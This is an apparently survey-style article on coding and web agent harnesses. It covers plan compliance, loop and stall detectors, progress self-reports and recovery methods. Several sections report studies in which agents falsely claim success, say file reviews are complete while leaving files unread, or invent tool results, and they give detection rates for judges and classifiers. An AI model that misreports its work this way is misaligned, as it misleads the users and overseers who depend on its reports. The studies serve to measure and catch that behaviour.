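Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan every five steps to keep it from fading as a run got longer. All four models fixed more issues, and the improvement persisted on the issues with stable outcomes.

But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Liu and colleagues explain that the reminders kept agents from wandering into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. Reading an unrelated directory still counts as navigation, so the compliance score does not reflect this kind of drift, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how well the agent is working.

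Repeating a four-line plan uses few tokens, but *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that inserting the entire system prompt again every few turns wastes tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that moment. Its harness instead sends a short reminder when a particular problem appears. If an agent tries to finish with an item still open on its todo list, the harness adds a user message naming that item, and the agent goes back to work. Other reminders tell the agent to reread a file and try again after a failed edit. The reminders only repeat instructions the agent already has, much like the per-turn instructions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

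### Harder issues

To check whether their results depended on contamination, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and designed to overlap less with training data. The models fixed so few of its 266 Python issues that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan.

On these issues, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up on reproduction tests early and checked their patches with existing tests. The two DeepSeek models often moved back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation.

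A set of 31 issues is too small for detailed comparisons. The selection also favours the standard plan, because the set includes only issues that this plan had already helped a model fix, perhaps by luck. Any other version of the plan would tend to look worse even if it were just as good.

### Plans that agents write themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models followed their own plans on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. Each model wrote a plan and then worked with it in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing other actions in between.

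Agents kept to their own plans in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, 12–25% on SWE-bench Verified, 28–45% on Mind2Web and 42–68% on WebArena, depending on the model. They kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps but 6% of those with more than ten.

Part of that decline comes from the strict definition, under which one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent that carried out each step 85% of the time would complete 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The check is also hard to apply consistently. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each of them was about the same.

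Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that control the order of work, so the model can't depart from the structure of its plan. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Version | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| One step at a time, revising the rest | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
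| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, and enforcing a fixed plan helped on ALFWorld but hurt on WebArena. The big gains came from the last two versions, which do more than enforce a plan. The last version gets several attempts at each task. With three retries, the version with separate workers reached 96% on ALFWorld, so extra attempts explain much of the advantage of trying several plans.

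The version that revises the remaining steps after each step is closest to a ledger. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it did slightly better than the fixed plan on every benchmark. With Qwen3.6-35B, revising raised success on ALFWorld from 55% to 66% but lowered it on SWE-bench Verified from 30% to 24% and on WebArena from 36% to 32%. Revising the plan therefore doesn't always help, since the model can also make it worse.

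### Judging the plan itself

Oota and colleagues had another model rate each plan's quality from 0 to 3, using a method from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). The judge has to rate the plan without considering how well the agent carried it out. It checks whether the available tools can perform each step and whether any step is unnecessary. If the agent re-planned, the judge also checks whether the agent explained why and whether the updated plan is identical to the one that had just failed.

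These ratings hardly predicted success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans scored 2.84 both when they were only in the prompt and when the harness ran them one step at a time, but the success rate was 48% in the first case and 64% in the second. For individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never above 0.18. Most average ratings were between 2.4 and 2.9, so the judge may not have separated good plans from bad ones well enough to show a relationship.

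Telling an agent to plan first doesn't reliably improve its results. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long, iterative coding tasks, compares a plain prompt with one that tells the agent to plan before coding. On one measure of solve rate, planning first lowered GPT-5.3 Codex from 26.0% to 21.4% and GPT-5.5 from 28.1% to 24.0%, but raised GPT-5.4 from 23.5% to 25.0%. On another, all three models gained between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points.

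### Plans in real coding sessions

Outside benchmarks, agents change their plans as they work, and the original plan may not be the right standard. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 2,646 recorded sessions in which a coding agent working for a real developer had stated a plan. Most of the recordings in their collection came from Claude Code. They sorted planned steps and actual actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured divergence as

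Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where P is the sequence of planned steps, L is the sequence of actions, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, but actually reads, runs, reads and writes. The longest common subsequence has two steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

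The average divergence was 0.357, and the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Both figures are rough. Sorting steps by type misses some departures from the plan, because an agent that plans to edit one file but edits another still matches its plan. The model that extracted the plans also added steps the agent had never stated. These made up about a fifth of the steps in a hand-checked sample, and some would count as abandoned.

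Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when the agent diverged more from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35), though the interval allows a moderate effect in either direction. The result would also fit if agents depart from their plans for good reasons about as often as for bad ones. A check that flags every departure would then count sensible re-planning as an error. For a ledger, it would make more sense to compare each action with the latest version of the plan and look for a recorded reason whenever the plan changes.

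In 535 sessions, the agent had both a structured task list and plans written in its messages, and the two matched poorly (an F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match). Agents usually wrote the task list early and based it on the user's request, while the plans in their messages came later and described the next few code changes. An agent can therefore abandon its stated next step and still be following its task list.

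The agent's closing report is a poor way to check whether it followed its plan. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match their actions. The further they departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the actions. A developer who reads only the report is therefore most likely to miss large changes of plan, and would need the log of tool calls to see them.

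## Detecting stalled work and false completion

The simplest stall detectors are small programs that look for repetition in the harness's log of tool calls. Others prompt the model to judge whether it is making progress, or check the work itself, for instance by running tests. Similar evidence can reveal false completion, in which an agent stops and reports success before the work is finished.

### Counting repeated calls

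Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, give the full stall rule of a harness they built for their experiments. A streak is the most recent run of calls with the same tool name and byte-for-byte identical arguments, and any different call ends it. The harness responds to the length of the streak:

- **Five identical calls:** the harness adds a reminder to the agent's input, once per streak. If the calls keep failing, the reminder tells the agent to read the error and try something different. Otherwise it tells the agent that it already has this result and should move on.
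- **Eight identical failing calls:** the harness ends the run. A call that the harness refused for lack of permission does not count as a failure.

Suppose a coding agent misspells a file name in one run and keeps rerunning a broken test in another:

| Call | Misspelled file | Streak | Broken test, same error each time | Streak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `invoces.py`: not found | 1 | `pytest test_export.py` | 1 |
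| 2 | Same call | 2 | `pytest -v test_export.py` | 1 |
| 3 | Same call | 3 | `pytest ./test_export.py` | 1 |
| 4 | Same call | 4 | `python -m pytest test_export.py` | 1 |
| 5 | Same call; reminder | 5 | `pytest -x test_export.py` | 1 |
| 8 | Same call; run ends | 8 | `pytest -q test_export.py` | 1 |

The rule catches the misspelled file but misses the broken test, because each command differs by a few characters. It also misses an agent that alternates between two failing calls, since each call ends the other's streak. Because only failing calls can end a run early, an agent that ignores the reminder and keeps rereading the same existing file can continue to the 300-step limit.

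The rule can also raise a false alarm. If an agent checks a long build every minute, the fifth check triggers a reminder that the agent already has the result, even if the build has progressed between checks.

*DeLoop* (2026) avoids this false alarm by comparing the outputs too. Each step has a signature xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), where κ(aₜ) is the tool call with formatting differences removed and oₜ is the output. A step is a repeat if its signature matches that of any earlier step. In one example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found as visited. It got the same coordinates each time, so the last two searches gave it no new information. However, a trivial change in the output can hide a repeat. Pytest, for instance, prints how long the tests took, so identical test runs can have different outputs.

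The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* computes a short fingerprint of each call's tool name and arguments and looks for repeats among the last 20 calls. Its developers added this after seeing agents read a non-existent file in a loop, and they report that it catches such loops within three repetitions. If it counts repeats that are not adjacent, the three rules compare as follows:

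| What the agent does | Streak of identical calls | Same call and output as any earlier step | Identical calls in the last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one failing call | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Alternates between two failing calls | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Reruns a failing test with different options | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Checks a build that is advancing | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
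| Reruns one test after each new edit | No alarm | Alarm only if the output is unchanged | False alarm |

Fan and colleagues kept their detector the same in all 176 experimental settings, so their results don't show whether it helps or whether five and eight are good thresholds.

Most frameworks also offer a turn limit, which eventually stops any loop it covers. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that the limit has to cover the path that repeats. For example, a limit on each agent's turns may not stop two agents that keep handing the same work back and forth.

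### Asking the agent about its progress

Magentic-One asks the model in every round whether work has stalled. This is useful because a model can recognise that six differently worded test commands are the same attempt, but models are not very accurate at judging their own progress.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The models' estimates of their own progress rose as they worked, but in the later stages were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high. One difficulty is that finished work can come undone, so the agent has to recheck conditions it met earlier as well as the result of its latest action. The models' forecasts of the final outcome started too high but gradually fell towards the true result during the run.

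*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that some models reported the stage of a task accurately at the start but less accurately in the middle. On τ²-bench, their wrong answers usually named a stage they had already passed, understating their progress. Models also changed their reports when the conditions for continuing changed but the progress did not. A harness therefore can't correct these reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

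An agent may not act on its own judgement, even a correct one. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept searching sources they had judged useless. Telling Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but whether it stopped had little to do with what it had found. Telling agents their budget made them stop near the deadline. Magentic-One's stall counter avoids this problem by turning the model's answers directly into a decision to re-plan.

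### Using tests as milestones

For coding tasks, a harness can measure progress by running tests after each change, without asking the model. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these test results to train coding agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turn out. If the only reward comes at the end of a run, a useless detour in a successful run gets the same reward as the edit that fixed the bug. SWE-MILE therefore adds a reward for steps that advance the work and a penalty for steps that set it back.

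It scores the state of the work, Φ, from two parts:

- **Navigation** is the average exposure of the files relevant to the fix. A file scores 0.2 once its path has appeared in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents.
- **Verification** is p − 0.1·[b > 0] − 0.5b. Here p is the share of target tests, which fail at the start and should pass at the end, that now pass. The share of previously passing tests that now fail is b, and [b > 0] is 1 if there are any such tests and 0 otherwise.

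The total is Φ = 0.05 × navigation + 0.2 × verification, and the reward for a step is the change in Φ. Suppose a bug involves two files, four target tests and 200 tests that already pass:

| Step | Navigation | Verification | Φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and finds both file names | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 |
| Reads the first file | 0.6 | 0 | 0.030 | +0.020 |
| Reads it again | 0.6 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
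| Edits it; two target tests pass | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.130 | +0.100 |
| Edits again; ten other tests break | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.105 | −0.025 |
| Repairs those; all target tests pass | 0.6 | 1 | 0.230 | +0.125 |

The fifth step shows how a checkpoint reveals a regression. The fixed penalty of 0.1 is needed because the passing tests usually outnumber the target tests by at least ten to one. Without it, breaking one of the 200 tests would lower the verification score by only 0.0025.

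Cui and colleagues also pass a fifth of each later reward back to earlier steps, discounted by 10% per step, because a good edit depends on the search before it. This makes the signal less precise. In the example, the useless second reading receives about 0.03 this way, more than the first reading received directly.

They tested the signals by removing them one at a time. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each issue:

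| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| All signals | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |
| Without navigation | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| Without verification | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| Without credit to earlier steps | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94.4 |
| Without any milestone signal | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |

Test results appear to be a better measure of progress than navigation. Removing them lowered performance by 3.1 and 3.5 points, while removing navigation lowered it by 1.8 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. But the comparison is uneven because test results have four times the weight of navigation in Φ. The ablation also measures how useful each signal is in training, which is only indirect evidence that it would detect a stall in a live run.

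The signals seem to discourage wasted work. Training without them raised the success rate but also lengthened the average run from about 80 turns to 116. With them, the model solved more issues in about the same number of turns as before.

A harness in ordinary use can't copy all of this, because SWE-MILE takes the relevant files from the known fix and the target tests from the benchmark. It can still run a project's existing tests after each edit and look for new failures. Cui and colleagues run the tests in a second copy of the project while the agent keeps working, which adds only about two seconds per run. New failures are not always a bad sign, since a large restructuring can break tests temporarily.

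### False claims of completion

Loop detection can't catch an agent that stops too early, and the agent's final message usually looks like a success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts how often agents claimed success in failed runs from τ²-bench and AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as payments and shopping.

| Setting | Failed runs | Runs in which the agent claimed success |
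|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These figures are shares of failures. Of all 9,876 τ²-bench runs, about 6% ended in a false claim. Among failures, the rate varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and excludes agents that always reported success and runs in which the agent reported nothing.

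The low telecom rate may be evidence that an outside check helps. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, while in telecom the simulated customer can also inspect the device and notice that it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain and differs from the others in many ways.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested twelve newer models on long but feasible work. They asked each model to review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems, and checked its tool calls to see which files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. All the files fitted in each model's context window, so no model skipped files for lack of space.

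In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

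Agents covered more files when they were required to delegate to subagents, but they did not disclose the gaps in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound successful, though they did not test this. They chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday tasks.

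A harness could ask another model to judge whether a run succeeded. Advani tried five models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the judge the benchmark's own task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, which is what false claims of success contain. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

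The classifier's reported results work out as follows for 1,000 runs that end in apparent success, of which about 70 are false:

| Runs sent to a person for review | False claims caught | False claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 138 |

Advani also reports that, when flagging 10% of runs for review, the classifier catches 72% of false claims and the best judge catches 13%. The comparison is unfair to the judge because its test set was about half false claims, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC scores, which don't depend on this proportion, still favour the classifier.

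### Stopping short of a number

Checking for completion is easiest when the user asks for a specific number of items. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, count a run as complete only when

|{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N,

where D is the set of distinct items the agent has submitted, V(x) is 1 if an outside program accepts item x, and N is the number requested. An agent that claims success below N has made a false completion. One that gives up or turns to the user below N, without claiming success, has stopped prematurely.

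In the main experiment, agents had to find between 10 and 100 items, such as files matching a description, in copies of three Python projects. Cai and colleagues compared a standard harness with one that refused to let the agent finish below N. A third harness also kept track of the work. It removed duplicate submissions and turned repeated searches into searches of the next page of results. The table gives success rates over 36 tasks for one of the two agent implementations they tested:

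| Harness | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8% | 31% | 17% |
| Refuses to finish below N | 3% | 39% | 22% |
| Also tracks the work | 72% | 72% | 78% |

Refusing to let the agent finish made little difference, and the small changes could be due to chance. Agents kept working, but about three-quarters or more of their submissions were duplicates. On a second set of tasks, small data checks and repairs, agents in the first two harnesses completed none of the 24 backlogs. With a harness that tracked the status of each unit, they completed between 25% and 50%.

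However, some of the gain from the tracking harness comes from the harness doing part of the agent's work. In an ablation with gpt-4.1, removing duplicates and remembering search pages raised success to 44%. Storing items the agent had seen, so that the harness could submit them, raised it further to 72%.

Cai and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with gpt-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items but only three of nine that asked for 100. A prompt telling them to track accepted items, rejected items, searches and the remaining count did not change either result. With nine tasks per condition, the test could detect only large effects, but the result fits the larger experiment, in which the agents did much better when software kept the count.

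### False alarms and missed stalls

A harness wastes the rest of its budget if it misses a stall, but restarting a run on a false alarm can discard work that was about to succeed. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these losses using recorded runs from two benchmarks, AutoLab, which has research-engineering tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE, which has software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Both grade intermediate submissions and keep the best, so the researchers could calculate what a run would have scored under a different stopping rule.

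| Rule | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh run when the agent quits, compared with a single run | +4.4 points | +3.5 points |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without a better score, compared with restarting only on quits | −4.6 points | −11.5 points |

Restarting stalled runs lowered scores because those runs often still had a lot to gain. In one AutoLab task, two runs of the same model had each gone about 10% of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained another 22.7, while the run at 91 gained only 1.0. A rule that counts only the time since the last improvement treats both runs the same.

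Zheng and colleagues express the choice as a comparison. Another step is worth taking if

π(x) · μ(g) > c,

where π(x) is the chance of a new best score after a time x without one, μ(g) is the expected size of the improvement when the run is g points below what other runs have reached, and c is the cost of the step. A stall lowers π but has no detectable effect on μ. A stalled run with a 5% chance of gaining 20 points is worth 1 point per step, whereas one that has just improved and has a 10% chance of gaining 2 points is worth only 0.2.

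On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, agents lost more by quitting than by stalling. Agents ended about 66% of AutoLab runs themselves, typically after using a third of the budget, and claimed completion in 87% of those runs. Similar runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

In these results, a stall is a period without a better score, during which the agent may be trying new ideas. An agent that repeats an identical failing call is much less likely to recover, so the results don't mean that a harness should ignore every stall. The calculation also assumes that a restarted agent behaves like the recorded ones. Estimating g requires scores from other runs of the same task, which a user with a new task won't have.

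A detector also has to distinguish a temporary fault from a permanent one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) contrasts a Git command that fails once and works on the next try with test files that the agent cannot read. If the agent gives up before retrying the Git command, it hands the task back too early. If it cannot read the test files, it should save its fix and report that the fix is unverified, because continuing would only waste the budget.

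Stopping a run that is likely to fail can still be worthwhile when computing is expensive. *AgentStop* (2026) trains a small supervisor to predict which agent runs on a user's own computer will fail. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs at step 5 cut wasted energy by up to 18–19% and reduced the agent's usefulness by less than 5%. The predictions were only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7, so the supervisor also stops some runs that would have succeeded. That may be acceptable on a laptop running on battery, but not when a failed task costs far more than the electricity saved.

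The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the harness does next. In Fan and colleagues' rule, a mistaken reminder at five calls adds a few dozen tokens, while mistakenly ending the run loses the agent's unfinished work. It makes sense that the harness ends the run only after eight calls, all of them failures.

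## Recovering from a failure: retry, repair or a new plan

An agent that notices a failure can respond in five ways, listed here from least to most work: repeat the action, change the action, split the step into smaller ones, revise the rest of the plan, or start over. The table shows each response for the headphone order from the first section, with a different problem in each row.

| Response | Example | What the agent keeps | When it fits |
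|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | The page timed out, so click "save address" again | Everything | The fault is temporary and doing the action twice does no harm |
| Change the action | Enter the postcode in the format the shop asks for | Everything | The error shows what was wrong with the action |
| Split the step | Open the account settings, add the address, then select it at the checkout | The facts and earlier changes; each smaller step may get its own short transcript | The step is right but too large to do in one go |
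| Revise the remaining plan | Listing B does not ship to the office, so switch to one that does | The facts, the finished steps and earlier changes; some systems clear the transcript | Later steps rely on something that turned out to be false |
| Start over | Empty the cart and begin a new search | At most a note on what went wrong | The mistake came early and later work depends on it |

The first four responses leave earlier changes in place. In a coding task, a wrong edit stays in the project after the agent revises its plan, unless the agent also reverts the edit.

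### Matching the response to the error

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by the action that should follow:

- **Transient**, such as a dropped connection: repeat the same call.
- **Fixable**, such as an edit command with an empty field that must contain text: call again with the correction that the error names.
- **Unrecoverable**, such as a denied permission: stop and tell the user.
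- **Ambiguous**, such as a missing file: the right action depends on the context.

Models often fail to retry even after a transient error, when a retry would work. Five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time, and one of the five never did. Agents also retry too often when a retry can't work.

Woo and colleagues added a note that described the failed call and how to respond, for example that retrying should succeed. They varied where the note appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the transcript. When they removed the failed call, Llama models often stopped instead of trying again. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new user message avoided this.

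They then built this version into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately makes tools fail. When the tool reported its error, the success rate rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. There was no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which includes tools that silently return corrupted data. Since the note tells the model what to do, these gains show that models follow good advice but don't show that they can diagnose errors themselves.

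Some agent frameworks already include similar handlers. Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, can retry a failed tool call up to three times, with guidance each time. Woo and colleagues found no controlled test of any of these handlers.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose it notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

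0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and the whole task with probability 0.988²⁰, or about 79%.

This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If it isn't, most of the gain disappears:

| Chance that a retry succeeds | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 0% | 36% |

In practice, retries do worse than first attempts because an agent fails more often on hard steps, and the same model with nearly the same prompt tends to make the same choice again. The extreme case is a deterministic model. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) rewinds a computer-use agent to an earlier state after an error. It raises the temperature for one model that normally runs at 0, a setting that removes random variation from the output, to keep the model from repeating the action that failed.

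Failures clustered on particular problems in *OptionWorld*, a benchmark of long-running personal assistants (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Six systems had to find and resolve 192 problems in simulated daily life, such as an insurer wrongly listing a premium as unpaid. Each system attempted every problem three times, and 64.8% of the failures were on problems that the same system failed all three times. If each system had failed at random at its own average rate, the share would have been about 41%.

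Switching to another model may help more than retrying with the same one. Five of the systems shared a harness, and in 305 of the 425 cases where one of them failed a problem three times, another solved it at least once. This comparison favors switching, though, because the other four had twelve attempts in total.

### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fix their own errors without help. They marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and checked whether the agent later resolved each one. In one example, an agent typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and reopened the airline's site.

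Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. In the 20-step example, these rates would give a 63% and a 50% chance of completing the task, respectively. The recovery rates come from different agents and models, and the web recordings had no screenshots, so the type of task may not explain the whole gap. Among the desktop agents, the rate ranged from 45.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

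The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. A harness that waits about three steps before intervening would therefore let the agent fix many errors itself. Magentic-One similarly re-plans after three stalled rounds, although one round can contain more than one step.

Partial recovery did not seem to help, since one unresolved error can be enough to fail a task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every marked error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

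Agents have more trouble when they take over another agent's failed attempt. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent software company Letta, describes a test in which a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, first attempts tasks from Terminal-Bench, and stronger models then continue from the failed runs. The stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% from the failed states.

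Task selection may explain some of this drop. If the 26.3% covers all the original tasks, it includes the easy ones that gpt-4o-mini solved, which the recovery test leaves out. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a clean start, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery, although it scored only 20.2% from a clean start.

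Letta also varied what the new model inherited. Models did worse than from a clean start when they got only the changed files and environment, worse still with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. This seems to conflict with Woo and colleagues, whose models did better when the failed call stayed in context. But one failed call is short and shows exactly what not to repeat, while the history of a failed run also contains all the bad reasoning that led to the failure. Letta's results support Magentic-One's choice to clear its agents' contexts when it re-plans.

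A benchmark can also hide how rarely agents recover. Some benchmarks restart an agent from a saved point several times and check whether the same recovery action comes out best each time. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that this measure cannot distinguish a pair of actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time from a pair that succeed 20% and 10%. If every action always fails, they tie every time, so the benchmark looks perfectly stable.

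### Scoring recovery in RigorBench

Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *RigorBench*, score how efficiently coding agents recover, not how often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

RE = 0.30 × 1/(1 + 0.2a) + 0.35 × s + 0.35 × (1 − w),

where a is the number of recovery attempts, s is a score for how varied the strategies were, and w is the share of all tokens spent on failed attempts.

They tested four harnesses on 100 tasks, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash:

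| Harness | Recovery efficiency |
|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.63 |
| Superpowers | 0.56 |
| Plain ReAct loop | 0.56 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.54 |

The formula doesn't include whether the agent fixed the problem, so these figures are not recovery rates. Suppose two agents get full marks for variety. One gives up after one attempt that used 10% of its tokens, and scores 0.92. The other succeeds on its third attempt after wasting 30% of its tokens, and scores 0.78.

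The formula also conflicts with one of the examples. Madiraju and Madiraju praise a run in which the agent replaced a failing date library with a newer one, and give the run 1.00 for recovery. One recovery attempt lowers the maximum to 0.95, so the scoring program may not have counted the switch as an attempt. They also built Agent-Rigor, the harness with the highest score, and disclose this conflict of interest.

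### Reflexion, ADaPT and AdaPlanner

In 2023, three research groups built agents around the more expensive responses, and later systems still use their ideas.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt. The environment resets, and the agent tries again with its recent reflections in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, a simple rule also ends an attempt when the agent repeats an action with the same result more than three times or takes more than 30 actions. With this method, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 attempts.

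Reflexion needs an environment that can reset and a signal that the attempt failed, and real shops and inboxes often provide neither. It also brought no improvement on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the researchers stopped after four attempts.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable. Agents sometimes invented results even when they could see the error message. When a tool silently returned only part of its output, they had no error to reflect on.

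Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, have the agent split a step only after it fails:

1. The agent attempts the whole task.
2. If it reports failure, a planner divides the task into a few subtasks. It joins them with "and" if the agent needs all of them, or "or" if any one will do.
3. The agent handles each subtask in the same way and splits it again if necessary, up to a fixed depth.

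ADaPT runs its planner only when the agent reports that it failed a step, so an easy task needs almost no extra computation. In the paper's tests, ADaPT raised success by up to 28 percentage points on ALFWorld and 27 on WebShop. However, if the agent wrongly reports success, ADaPT does not split the step.

In *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), the agent revises the remaining plan. The model writes the plan as a Python program with a check after each part, such as whether the agent is holding the object it was supposed to pick up. If a check fails, the model gets the error along with what has happened so far, rewrites the plan and resumes from the point of failure. If the result fits the plan, the model only extracts the details that later steps need. The checks serve a similar purpose to the kernels that PLANEX tested on Shakey, but a language model writes them and may leave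 one out.

### Saving the old plan or writing a new one

*Plan Reuse Versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) shows that, for classical planners like STRIPS, repairing a plan by modifying it is as hard in the worst case as planning from scratch. A program that could always modify plans efficiently could also plan efficiently from scratch, by starting with an empty plan and modifying it to reach the goal.

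If the program must also keep as much of the old plan as possible, the problem can be even harder than planning from scratch, because not every working plan will do. These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler do not rule out savings in particular cases. A language model can write a repaired plan or a new one in a single call, so it faces a different trade-off. Keeping the old plan preserves the work already done but may also preserve the mistake.

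Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested an agent that makes this choice itself. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest GameStop and setting it as the home store. The agent works as follows:

1. A planner writes a list of subgoals, either in ordinary sentences or in PDDL, a formal planning language that states what each action requires and achieves.
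2. An executor carries out each subgoal with clicks, searches and other actions.
3. A model checks whether the page now satisfies the subgoal.
4. If a subgoal fails repeatedly, the planner sees the history and decides whether it can save the old plan. If it answers yes, it writes only the remaining steps. If not, it writes a complete new plan.

Each run allows one re-plan. In one example, the agent had to find deals for a particular amusement park. It tried and failed three times to choose the park from a drop-down menu, clicking the menu between attempts. The check then correctly marked the subgoal as failed. A person's plan for the same task was to go directly to the park's page.

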